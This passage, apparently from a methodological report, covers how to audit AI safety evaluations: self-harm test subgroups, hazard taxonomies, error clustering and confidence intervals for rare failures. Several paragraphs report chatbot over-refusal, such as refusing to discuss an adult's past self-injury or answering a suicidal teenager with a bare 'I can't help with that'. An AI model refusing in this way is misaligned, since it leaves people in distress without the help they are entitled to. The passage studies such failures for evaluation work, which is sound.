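The 23 single-axis subgroups are worth reporting in full. With 1,000 evenly spread cases, each language would have 100 and each harm type about 333. Combinations need a stricter rule:

- Add a combination only if a failure there could contribute to death, serious injury or serious illness, and somebody can explain in a sentence why the model should do worse there than the single-axis results would suggest.
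- Rank the combinations that qualify by severity, then by occurrence times difficulty of detection.
- Work down the list until the budget for writing and labelling cases runs out.
- Publish the combinations that were considered and dropped, with the reasons.

The first rule excludes combinations mainly through its second condition, a plausible mechanism, because nearly every combination in this schema is severe. The mechanism should come from evidence where there is any. For example, the MultiJail results showed unexpectedly difficult prompts clustering in Javanese and Swahili, which is a reason to cross language with other axes.

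The table applies the method to six possible failures. The scores are invented and run from 1 to 4, where 4 means most severe, most frequent or hardest to detect.

| Possible failure | Reason to expect it | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a hint of suicidal intent late in a long conversation | The remark that explains the hint came many messages earlier | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
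| Gives a teenager extreme dieting advice | The request looks like an ordinary fitness question | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Misses a hint of suicidal intent in Swahili | The idioms are rare in the training data | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| Gives dangerous details inside a story | Fiction gets more latitude than direct requests | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Refuses to discuss an adult's past self-injury | The model reacts to alarming words | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
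| Recommends a helpline that doesn't work in the user's country | Most of the training examples are American | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

The dieting failure ranks second by product alone. Sorting by severity first moves it to fourth, behind the three failures that could contribute to a death. But anorexia can kill, and a clinician might well score that failure's severity as 4, which would raise its product to 36 and put it at the top of the list by either method. A one-point disagreement can change which subgroup gets tested, so more than one clinician should score severity, and the audit should publish the scores.

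The refusal to discuss past self-injury does not meet the severity condition. The audit should still include it as a form of over-refusal, but can report it in a general result with other refusals instead of as its own subgroup.

The hospital's occurrence scale would not work for a large chat service. More than a million ChatGPT users a week have conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so almost any failure among them will happen several times a day and score 4. An auditor should instead define the scale by rate, such as failures per million conversations. Before launch, occurrence scores will mostly be guesses, which is another reason to put severity first.

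An auditor who writes the test conversations already knows the language and length of each one and the user's stated age. Labels that require judgement, such as whether a remark is a hint, take the most work. Real conversations need labels on most axes. If three annotators each label 1,000 conversations on five axes, they make 15,000 judgements. At 30 seconds each, that is 125 hours of work, and conversations with more than ten messages would take longer.

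### Published taxonomies as schemas

An auditor can start from a published list of hazards. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *AIR-BENCH 2024*, tested 22 models on 5,694 prompts in 314 categories, arranged in four levels. The categories come from *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024), which drew them from eight sets of government rules and 16 company policies. AILuminate has only 12 hazard categories, which an open working group agreed on. The newest of the three lists, the Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy, has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. Artificial Analysis developed it with NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies, and published it alongside its Safety Index in December 2026.

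| | AIR-Bench 2024 | AILuminate v1.0 | Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm types | 314 | 12 | Five areas, with examples |
| Place of self-harm | One of 45 mid-level categories, divided further | One of the 12 | An example under "content" |
| Language | Variants in uncommon dialects | English at launch | Not in the published outline |
| Directness | Variants that cite an authority | Two types of user | Not in the published outline |
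| Conversation length | Not an axis | Single messages only | Not in the published outline |
| User age | Not an axis | Not an axis | Not in the published outline |

All three mainly classify harm, so they help with the first axis of the self-harm schema but not with the circumstances in which a harm arises. Those circumstances produced most of the plausible failures in the worked example. AILuminate comes closest to covering them, with one type of user who asks for harmful content outright and another who knows a little about safety measures and might claim to be a researcher. Neither is an expert attacker. MLCommons has since added French and Chinese versions, but it acknowledges that the test still leaves out hazards that need a longer context or repeated interaction.

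Zeng and colleagues found that models generally refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders. AILuminate's single self-harm grade would average out this difference. But AIR-Bench has only about 18 prompts per category, compared with AILuminate's 1,000. About six of the 18 are distinct requests, and the rest reword them in a dialect or attribute them to an authority. AIR-Bench is therefore better for finding possible weaknesses, while AILuminate can measure a broad category much more precisely.

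How a taxonomy divides topics also matters. A chatbot that agrees with a depressed user that life is pointless might be failing on self-harm, sycophancy or both. The Enterprise taxonomy puts self-harm under content and sycophancy under human-AI interaction, an area it leaves for future tests. AILuminate counts every unsafe response against the prompt's category. If the response to a health-advice prompt encourages disordered eating, the self-harm grade does not change. Ghosh and colleagues list this as a limitation and may classify responses by their actual harm in future.

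The definition of a failure deserves as much attention as the categories. AIR-Bench gives full marks to any refusal. AILuminate fails a response on self-harm only if it enables, encourages or endorses the act. A model that answered a suicidal teenager with "I can't help with that" would pass both tests. KORA, a taxonomy of risks to children, also includes content that "inadequately responds" to suicide or self-injury. An auditor who wants to know whether an assistant is safe for people in distress needs a criterion like KORA's, because better subgroups will not reveal harmful refusals that the test scores as passes.

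### What the author leaves out

The most basic limit of schema completion is the schema author's understanding. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that if an important subgroup is missing from the list, the method does not protect against failures there. Later in the hip-fracture audit, a review of errors revealed a weakness on abnormal bones that the standard subgroups had not covered.

Experts in AI safety also overlook some risks. Zeng and colleagues defined 45 mid-level risk categories and found that three earlier benchmarks covered 12, 23 and 32 of them. None of the three tested automated decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a loan, although the EU, the US and China all mention this risk in their rules. But a list compiled from rules and policies leaves out harms that no government or company has yet written down.

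Culture also limits which subgroups get listed. An international team wrote AILuminate's standard, but it wrote in American English, followed US norms and held no public comment period. For a later Hindi version, MLCommons commissioned the Indian organisation Tattle to write prompts on hate and sex-related crimes with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers. The main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture.

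Schemas also go out of date. AILuminate's first public draft, *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024), had 13 hazard categories, and version 1.0 had 12. Company policies change too, as when OpenAI dropped its specific rule on military uses in January 2024. Zeng and colleagues found that newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of requests for such uses. An auditor whose schema followed company policy would have deleted the category just as the behaviour changed. New products also create gaps, because a list written for text chat covers little about agents or images. MLCommons describes separate work on both in *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

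### Labels from a model

Using a language model as the annotator makes a detailed schema affordable, but the annotator may share the tested model's weaknesses. Suppose 100 conversations contain hints of suicidal intent, and the tested model misses the hints in 40 of them. The annotator misses the hints in 30, all among the 40 that the tested model missed. The subgroup now has 70 conversations and 10 failures, so the measured failure rate is 14% instead of 40%. If the annotator had missed 30 at random, the subgroup would still have shrunk, but its failure rate would have stayed near 40%. The two models' mistakes are likely to overlap when both learned from similar text.

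Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o both to draft most of the grading instructions for AIR-Bench and to grade the responses, including those of other OpenAI models. They acknowledged the risk of bias, checked the grades against human judgements, and found good agreement, with a kappa of 0.86. An earlier method that used one set of instructions for every category had a much lower reported kappa of 0.69. But 0.86 is an average over many kinds of prompt, so the grader could still be unreliable on a few of the 314 categories.

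AILuminate combines the judgements of several models, partly so that no grader can favour its own developer's systems. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake that they all make. The better check is to have experts label a random sample of cases, including ones that the model placed outside the subgroup. If they reviewed only the conversations that the model had flagged, they would never find the 30 missing hints.

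### The case for a shared list

Despite these gaps, a fixed list has two advantages that more flexible methods lack. The first is that it allows comparison, which is often impossible when every developer chooses its own tests. For *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues looked for published results from 24 prominent models on five safety benchmarks. For 13 of the models they found none, either from the developer or from the benchmarks' creators. Common tests can supply the missing results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, for example, now has the responses of 81 models to the same 400 harmful requests.

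Fixing the list in advance also prevents cherry-picking. The self-harm schema has 3,519 possible subgroups, so developers and critics could easily find some that support their case. If the schema is dated, readers can check whether either side planned its comparison before testing. Testing many planned subgroups still requires a statistical correction, because some differences can appear by chance.

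I think the argument about selective reporting is the stronger of the two for rare and serious cases. Comparing developers requires a list that many organisations will accept, which is why Ghosh and colleagues wanted theirs to be simple. A simple list will usually be too coarse to isolate a case like a hint of suicidal intent in a long conversation in Swahili. But an auditor can guard against selective reporting by committing to a detailed list before testing, even if nobody else uses that list.

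A developer can serve both aims by reporting a shared set of broad categories in every test and adding a short, dated list of subgroups specific to its product. When the categories change, running one model under both versions shows how much of any difference comes from the new categories. Publishing the result for each test case, as the HarmBench page does, lets later auditors relabel old results to include subgroups the original author missed.

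## Finding subgroups that nobody listed

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) describe in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* how they found that the Adelaide hip-fracture detector was weak on abnormal bones, which no planned subgroup had covered. On 400 X-rays, half of which showed a fracture, the model had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. It missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, an error rate of 2.5%. The team had planned to break down the results by patient sex and age and by fracture position and severity. Nothing in those tables looked unusual. The model had a lower AUC than the radiologists only on subtle fractures, of which there were just nine.

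A radiologist then reviewed the errors and noticed that abnormal bones and joints were unusually common among them. The team relabelled the test set and found six such cases, with either a severely deformed thigh bone at the hip or Paget's disease, which disturbs the renewal of bone. The model got three of the six wrong, so these cases made up 1.5% of the test but 30% of the errors. The team had planned subgroups by characteristics of the patient and the fracture, but not by the condition of the surrounding bone. Six cases are too few to establish the true error rate, and the team treated the finding as a possible weakness to investigate.

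The audit also found a problem at a second hospital. On 81 X-rays from Stanford, the AUC was 0.980, not significantly different from before, but sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. The fractures still mostly scored higher than the healthy hips, but ten of the 40 were missed because they scored below 0.62, the threshold that had worked in Adelaide. The model would have been unusable at Stanford without a lower threshold. Lowering it to 0.0001 brought sensitivity back to 97%, but also caused false alarms on 12% of the healthy hips.

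### Error auditing

The radiologist's review is an example of error auditing, which means reviewing a system's errors for a property they share. A careful audit has five steps:

1. Run the system on labelled cases and collect its errors, keeping misses apart from false alarms.
2. Look through the errors for a shared property that the schema lacks.
3. Label every case in the test for that property, including the cases that the system got right.
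4. Compare the error rate of the cases that have the property with the overall rate.
5. Check the difference on new cases.

The third step takes the most work, but without it the auditor can't tell whether a property is common among the errors or just common. If 60% of a chatbot's failures are in English, that is no sign of a weakness in English when 70% of the prompts are. The two comparisons an auditor might make are equivalent:

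(share of errors with the property) / (share of all cases with it) = (error rate with the property) / (overall error rate).

For abnormal bones, the left side is 30%/1.5% and the right side is 50%/2.5%. Both equal 20.

The same kind of review uncovered the chest-drain problem. According to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' 2020 paper, the method's main advantages are that the auditor is not limited to what a schema's author expected and needs extra labels only for properties that look suspicious. But the auditor has to recognise the pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce only one error or none. If one case in 1,000 belongs to a subgroup, a random test of 400 cases has a 67% chance of including none from that subgroup.

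A single striking error is also hard to interpret. The hip model missed one badly displaced fracture that a person would have easily spotted. Heat maps of the regions that influenced the model suggested that it relied on a curved line along the inner edge of the bone, and the displaced pieces may have formed a similar line. If so, the model could miss other severe fractures for the same reason. But heat maps of this kind have known faults, and the audit team concluded that it could establish very little from one error.

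### Clustering the cases

Automated subgroup discovery usually starts by representing each case as a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that similar cases get similar lists. For images and text, a neural network normally produces these numbers, either the tested model or a different one. A clustering algorithm then groups vectors that lie close together. The auditor compares the clusters' error rates, and a person looks at the worst clusters and tries to name what the cases in each have in common.

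The simplest clustering algorithm is k-means. The user chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the vectors. It assigns each case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

In 2020, Oakden-Rayner's team used k-means to cluster test images from three datasets, one class at a time, using vectors from the tested network and values of k from 2 to 5. For each k, they took the two clusters, each with more than 100 cases, whose error rates differed most. They then chose the pair whose centres were furthest apart. The table shows how common certain known subclasses were in the chosen clusters.

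| Class | Subclass | Share of whole class | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | With a chest drain | 80% | 17% | 84% |
| Carnivores (CIFAR-100) | Bears | 20% | 36% | 6% |
| Outdoor scenes (CIFAR-100) | Forests | 20% | 36% | 8% |
| Household objects (CIFAR-100) | Lamps | 20% | 28% | 12% |
| Abnormal limb (MURA) | Metal implants | 11% | 29% | 26% |
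| Abnormal limb (MURA) | Degenerative joint disease | 43% | 12% | 8% |

The method worked well on collapsed lungs. Anyone comparing the two clusters would quickly notice that most images in one had a drain and most in the other did not. The method failed on MURA, where the clusters contained similar shares of both subclasses even though the model was much better at detecting metal than joint disease.

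The procedure may have only partly succeeded even with drains. If those two clusters made up the whole class, the high-error cluster held only about 6% of all the cases and a quarter of the cases without a drain. The minimum of 100 cases also rules out small subgroups, such as the six abnormal hips.

### GEORGE, Domino and SubROC

In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) found that k-means often missed small clusters even when they were well separated from the rest. Their method, GEORGE, compresses the vectors to fewer dimensions and automatically chooses the number of clusters using a score for how distinct they are. It then splits the clusters further to find small groups, and discards splits that look spurious.

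GEORGE was tested on datasets with known weak subgroups. Recall is the share of the subgroup that ended up in the best-matching cluster, and precision is the share of that cluster that belonged to the subgroup. GEORGE reached at least the figures shown in the stated share of training runs.

| Weak subgroup | Share of its class | Runs | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 8s, made rare on purpose | 1.2% | 80% | 74% | 54% |
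| Water birds photographed on land | 5% | 100% | 91% | 19% |
| Blond men | 6% | 100% | 88% | 14% |
| Harmless skin lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 70% | 92% | 77% |

GEORGE captured most of each subgroup, but some clusters also contained many other cases. A person looking at a cluster in which one face in seven is a blond man might not guess what was wrong. The other cases also raise the cluster's accuracy. On the face dataset, the model was 96% accurate overall, 40% accurate on its worst subgroup, and 57% accurate on GEORGE's worst cluster. An auditor would learn that the model had a serious weakness but would underestimate it.

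The skin-lesion result is the most encouraging because GEORGE found a subgroup that was missing from the schema. About half of the pictures of harmless lesions included a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of the runs, GEORGE also split the images without a patch. At least 77% of the lesions in one resulting cluster had needed a biopsy, compared with less than 7% in every other cluster. The model's AUC was 0.957 overall and 0.875 for this harder group.

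*Domino* (2022) takes its vectors from CLIP, a separate model that places pictures and captions in the same space. This allows the program to suggest a phrase for each cluster. Domino also groups cases by what the tested model predicted. In a version that Bissoto and colleagues adapted for medical images, the algorithm looks for clusters S₁, S₂ and so on that maximise

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ,

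where zᵢ is the vector for image i and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. When γ is 0, only the vectors matter, and as γ increases the predictions matter more. The original version also uses the correct labels, which helps it gather cases that the model got wrong in the same way. When Bissoto and colleagues raised γ, the differences in performance between clusters grew, but past a certain point the clusters became less coherent.

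To test Domino on a known subgroup, researchers added an artificial hospital tag to chest X-rays, more often to those that showed disease, and trained a model on the altered images. Domino received no labels for the tag, but where its clusters separated tagged from untagged images more cleanly, they closely reflected the model's performance on each group. An analysis based on a different, labelled artefact missed most of the performance gap between the two groups. However, a tag is a simple visual feature, and many clinical differences are subtler.

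Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025), in *SubROC*, use no vectors at all. Their program searches combinations of facts that the dataset already records, such as women who live in rural areas. Each result therefore comes with a description, but the program can't find a property that nobody recorded. At its simplest, the score for subgroup s is

nₛ^α · bₛ^β · (AUC of all cases − AUC of the subgroup),

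where nₛ is the number of cases and bₛ measures how evenly they divide into positives and negatives. The user chooses α and β to set how much size and balance count.

Without these weights, the search tends to return tiny groups with extreme results. On a dataset of about 49,000 people, the top five groups averaged 27 members and had an AUC 0.92 below the overall figure, but none of the differences was statistically significant on separate data. The full method, with both weights set to 1, returned groups averaging about 6,500 people, with an AUC 0.06 below the overall figure. Of its first 100 candidates, 77 passed the significance test.

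Favouring large groups could be a drawback for an auditor looking for rare failures. Siegl and colleagues tested this by reversing the model's scores for a subgroup of 54 people, which cut the subgroup's AUC from 0.90 to 0.10. The full method ranked this subgroup at the top under all three sets of weights they tried. But the search missed it when they replaced AUC with either of two other performance measures, so a search can overlook even an extreme failure if it uses an unsuitable measure.

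### Features that the network ignores

Clustering a model's own vectors works only if the vectors reflect the cause of the failure. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that they often don't. Training encourages a network to ignore nuisance features, such as the noise pattern of a particular scanner. If the vectors omit that pattern, clustering can't group images by it, even when the noise causes the errors.

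Sohoni and colleagues argued earlier, however, that if a network is less accurate on one subgroup of a class than on another, the distributions of its final vectors for the two subgroups must differ to some extent. The network's prediction is a fixed function of its final vector, so if the distributions were identical, it would make errors on both subgroups at the same rate. A larger gap in accuracy means that the two sets of vectors are easier to separate.

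This argument correctly shows that a failure must leave a trace in the model's vectors, but the trace may not reveal the cause. Suppose a model mistakes some collapsed lungs for healthy ones. The model's vectors for these images will resemble those for healthy lungs whether the cause was scanner noise, the small size of the collapse or the lack of a drain. Clustering might put all the missed cases in one group, in which a reviewer could find no shared cause.

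One remedy is to take the vectors from a different network, as Domino does. When Sohoni and colleagues ran GEORGE on vectors from a general image model, the precision of the cluster of blond men rose from 14% to 93%, although recall fell from 88% to 68%. On their other datasets, the tested model's own vectors worked better overall, so auditors should try vectors from more than one source.

Halimi and colleagues build their vectors with a Fourier transform instead of a neural network. They measure how much of each X-ray consists of broad shading and how much of fine detail, then cluster images with similar profiles. The model's AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same size and mix of diagnoses. For fluid around the lungs in the NIH data, the AUC was 0.645 on the worst cluster, compared with 0.824 to 0.863 on subgroups based on age, sex or the angle of the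 X-ray.

That worst group is a weak example of a subgroup, though. The figure of 0.645 matches the result for a catch-all group, which merges every cluster of fewer than ten images. Of nine combinations of disease and hospital data, the model did worse on the catch-all group than its average in seven and better in two. The images had no obvious visual or demographic feature in common, so an auditor could not describe the weakness, although a hospital could send such unusual images to a doctor.

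*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from named properties instead. Its method, CAPRA, predicts missing facts, such as the patient's age group or the image quality, from the image and uses a small labelled set to correct the predicted probabilities. CAPRA's subgroups are easy to interpret, but somebody has to choose the properties first, so the method is closer to schema completion with few labels than to a search for unknown subgroups.

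CAPRA's subgroups agreed with the most important known source of failure on 83% of eye photographs and 82% of skin lesions, while two competing methods reached at most 38%. On chest X-rays, however, CAPRA reached 71%, compared with 84% for ExMap, which clusters heat maps of what influenced the model.

Li and colleagues also count a smaller performance gap between the inferred subgroups as a better result. This is questionable for an audit, which is meant to find the true gap. On skin lesions, the gap was 33 percentage points with the true labels but only 11 with CAPRA's. On chest X-rays, the true gap was 6 points. CAPRA's estimate of 23 was too high, but much closer than ExMap's 63.

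### Whether people can interpret the clusters

*GH-ESD* (2025) points out that most benchmarks for these methods use known and fairly simple patterns, such as birds on the wrong background. Success on these benchmarks is limited evidence that a method will help someone find an unfamiliar weakness.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with naturally occurring errors. They showed 15 computer science students groups of everyday photographs that an object-detection model had processed. Domino produced some of the groups, and PlaneSpot, another clustering method, produced others. The rest were random collections of the model's errors. For each group, the students described the kind of picture they thought the model did badly on. The researchers then checked the model's accuracy on up to 40 pictures that fitted the description. They counted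 the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that object.

The students were correct for 73% of the Domino groups, 49% of the PlaneSpot groups and 35% of the random groups. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The random groups resemble an error audit that stops after the second step, and in this setting such an audit would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time. A radiologist looking at X-rays might do better than students looking at photographs. The study also provides little evidence about rare subgroups, because the researchers left out 44 of the 180 descriptions when they could not find at least 15 matching pictures for each.

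Descriptions that fitted their group well were no more likely to be correct than descriptions in general. When at least 15 of a group's 20 pictures matched the student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% across all the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithms look for errors. For example, a group might contain giraffes behind trees that the model missed, even though it detects most other giraffes behind trees. An auditor must therefore test the description on matching cases from outside the group.

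People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group. For the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, all three descriptions matched only 25% of the time, and all three differed 30% of the time. It is therefore better to ask several people and test each answer than to rely on one reviewer.

A language model could save time by writing the description, but Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) warn in *CB-SLICE* that its explanation may be misleading because it isn't based on how the tested model reached its answer. Their method works on models that first predict readable concepts, such as "dark skin", and then base the diagnosis on them. Researchers can change one concept at a time and measure its effect on the diagnosis. Most models, including chatbots, don't predict readable concepts before giving an answer.

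### Finding shared failures in language models

Clustering transcripts is harder than clustering X-rays because text vectors tend to reflect the subject of a conversation. A student who hints at suicide while discussing exams may end up in a cluster about exams, far from a person who hints at it while discussing debts. *ProbeLLM* (2026) tries to solve this by clustering failures using vectors that reflect how the model failed as well as what the user asked. A language model then describes each cluster based on its typical failures and some from its edge. Each edge failure is paired with a similar case that the tested model handled correctly, which helps the describing model identify what distinguishes failures from successes.

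ProbeLLM's clustering algorithm sets aside isolated failures as noise. This makes the clusters cleaner, but a rare and serious failure may appear only once in a test, so a person should read the failures it sets aside.

*FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail on them. Using the results of 18 models on 1,253 difficult tasks, it found 25 clusters, 87% of which included tasks from more than one benchmark. A developer who looked at each benchmark separately would miss those connections. The pattern of failures across models was more useful for grouping the tasks than their wording. But the clusters overlapped heavily, with a separation score of 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1. Tasks that every model fails also have the same pattern, so the pattern alone cannot distinguish the causes of those failures.

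Other methods have a language model read the failures directly. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) first produces a short description of each failure, then builds a list of failure types case by case. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) compares each wrong answer with requirements taken from correct answers, then sorts the errors into categories. Its default limit of 25 categories keeps the list readable but could merge a rare failure into a broader type.

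Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested whether such methods can recover known weaknesses. They chose labelled groups of questions, such as particular types of school mathematics problem, where a model got at least a third of the answers wrong. They gave the model's mistakes, without the labels, to four discovery methods and had another language model rate how well each method recovered the known groups.

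The simplest method gave GPT-4o all the mistakes and asked what they had in common. It scored higher than IntegrAI, an established clustering method, in five of seven comparisons and tied in one. A method that also showed GPT-4o the correctly answered questions did worse than the simplest one in six of the seven. This is surprising, because an auditor needs the correct cases to tell a weakness from a topic that is merely common. One possible reason is that the ratings measured recall, which does not penalise a method for also listing false patterns.

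Stringham and colleagues counted a group as weak only if its error rate was high. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such groups, which accounted for 38% of its errors, while the stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. The rest of GPT-4o's errors came from groups with lower error rates. As models improve, auditors may have to look for less obvious patterns. For serious harms, they also need a much lower error-rate threshold, because even one failure in 50 conversations about suicide would matter.

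Some evidence suggests that people can use such patterns once they are found. In a user study by Stringham and colleagues, teaching people a model's known weaknesses helped them predict when it would fail. In an earlier study, similar teaching did not make people working with GPT-3.5 Turbo more accurate. The two results are compatible, because someone who knows that a model is likely to be wrong may not know the right answer. But a reliable warning could prompt them to consult an expert.

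All these methods search cases that somebody has already collected. An automated auditing agent is a language model that creates new ones. It proposes a possible weakness, writes conversations to test for it, reads the responses and chooses the next test. It can also change one property at a time, for instance by placing the same hint of suicidal intent early in one conversation and late in another. This gives better evidence about the cause of a failure than a cluster of existing transcripts, in which many properties vary together.

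An agent's results still don't measure failure rates, because if it keeps exploring wherever it finds problems, failures will be far more common in its transcripts than in ordinary use. It can also miss failures that it doesn't recognise as failures, and a fixed list of misbehaviours, like the one the judge uses in Anthropic's simulated investigations, limits what it reports. To measure a weakness that an agent has found, a tester has to define the subgroup in words, collect a fresh sample of cases that fit the definition, and count the failures.

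## How many test cases a rare subgroup needs

A handful of test cases from a subgroup can be enough to suggest a severe weakness, but showing that failures are very rare can take tens of thousands. Either way, the tester should report a confidence interval, a range of true failure rates compatible with the observed data. If many testers each drew a new random sample and calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate.

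### Intervals near zero

The usual method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of a large sample approximately follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If k of n cases fail, the observed rate is p̂ = k/n, and the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

This method works well for 500 failures in 10,000 cases. But if no cases fail, p̂ is 0 and the interval runs from 0 to 0, which would mean that the model never fails. If the true failure rate is 1% and the tester tries 100 cases, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures, and the interval then excludes the true rate. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

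Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that the t-interval, a similar method, contained the true rate 72% of the time with 15 pass/fail results and 91% with 100. The Wilson interval, published in 1927, contained it close to 95% of the time at every sample size.

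Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. They consider the exact Clopper-Pearson interval wider than necessary. But the extra width seems reasonable for a claim that a dangerous failure is rare, because the exact interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true rate, whatever that rate is.

In the hip-fracture audit, the model got three of six abnormal bones wrong. The exact 95% interval for its error rate on such bones is 12% to 88%. If the true rate were 12%, three or more errors in six cases would have a 2.5% chance, and if it were 88%, three or fewer would. Even 12% is nearly five times the model's overall error rate of 2.5%. But the calculation assumes that the team chose the subgroup before seeing the errors. Here, the errors drew attention to it, so the evidence is weaker than the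 interval implies.

### No failures in n cases

If the true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so this simplifies to p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

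| Cases, none of which failed | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.01% |

Fifty test cases with no failures still allow a failure rate of up to about 6% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no failures. These are one-sided bounds, which put the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper bound for 50 cases to 7.1%.

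A tester should plan for more than the minimum of 30,000 cases, because even a good model may fail once. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, would get through 30,000 cases without a failure only 22% of the time. After one failure, the upper bound on the rate is about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 47,000 cases to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the tester must divide the bound by 0.8, which raises it to about 7% for 50 cases with no detected failures.

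### Many prompts or many samples

A tester can collect 1,000 responses by sending 1,000 prompts once each or by sending 10 prompts 100 times each. The second test says much less about other prompts. Suppose there are J prompts with m responses to each, and prompt i has its own failure rate pᵢ. The variance of the estimated average rate is

τ²/J + w/(Jm),

where τ² is the variance of the rates between prompts and w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the randomness within a prompt. Taking more samples per prompt reduces only the second term.

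Suppose a model always fails on 5% of the prompts in a subgroup and never fails on the rest. A random set of 10 prompts has a 60% chance of containing none that cause failures. If a tester then collected 1,000 responses to those 10 prompts, all of them would be clean, and applying the rule of three to the responses would give a failure rate below 0.3%. The correct calculation uses the number of prompts, 10, as the sample size, which gives an upper bound of 26%.

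The wording of a request can greatly change a model's chance of giving a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues had Grok 3 reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make harmful answers more likely. The open model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%. The worst of 25 is an extreme case by design, but repeating the original question any number of times would not have revealed it.

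Repeats still help find failures that happen only some of the time. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and the small open model Gemma 3N E4B, on about 225 prompts from AIR-Bench. Broadwater first collected three responses to each prompt at temperature 0, the least random setting. In 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs, none of the three was a failure.

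Broadwater then collected 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Prompts that had looked safe often failed intermittently, even at temperature 0. Models with similar scores on the short test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized only after 20 to 50 responses.

Three responses to a prompt were not enough because, by the bounds in the table, three clean responses are compatible with a failure rate of 63% on that prompt. Broadwater's schedule also gives the weakest evidence at the highest temperature, where 20 clean responses are still compatible with a rate of 14%.

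As responses accumulate, the share of prompts with at least one failure can only grow, but the expected failure rate per response stays the same. Broadwater's description of failure rates as rising with the number of samples is therefore misleading. A short test gives a noisy estimate of the per-response rate but does not consistently underestimate it.

The share of prompts with at least one failure can also become too sensitive to grading errors as the number of attempts grows. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. But a judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would, on average, record at least one failure for 63% of requests that the model answered safely all 10,000 times. Some of the increase could therefore be false alarms.

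The right mix of new prompts and repeats depends on whether a claim is about a fixed set of questions or the wider population of similar questions. Repeats can make a score on the fixed set as precise as the tester likes, but they can't do the same for an estimate of the population score. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* points out that two models may therefore differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. Claims about a subgroup are nearly always about a population, so testers should generally spend their budget on new prompts before repeats.

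Prompts that resemble one another raise a similar problem. The 18 or so prompts in an AIR-Bench category are versions of about six requests, so a tester who treats them as independent will report too narrow an interval. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that represented clusters of related prompts gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

### Failures under repeated use

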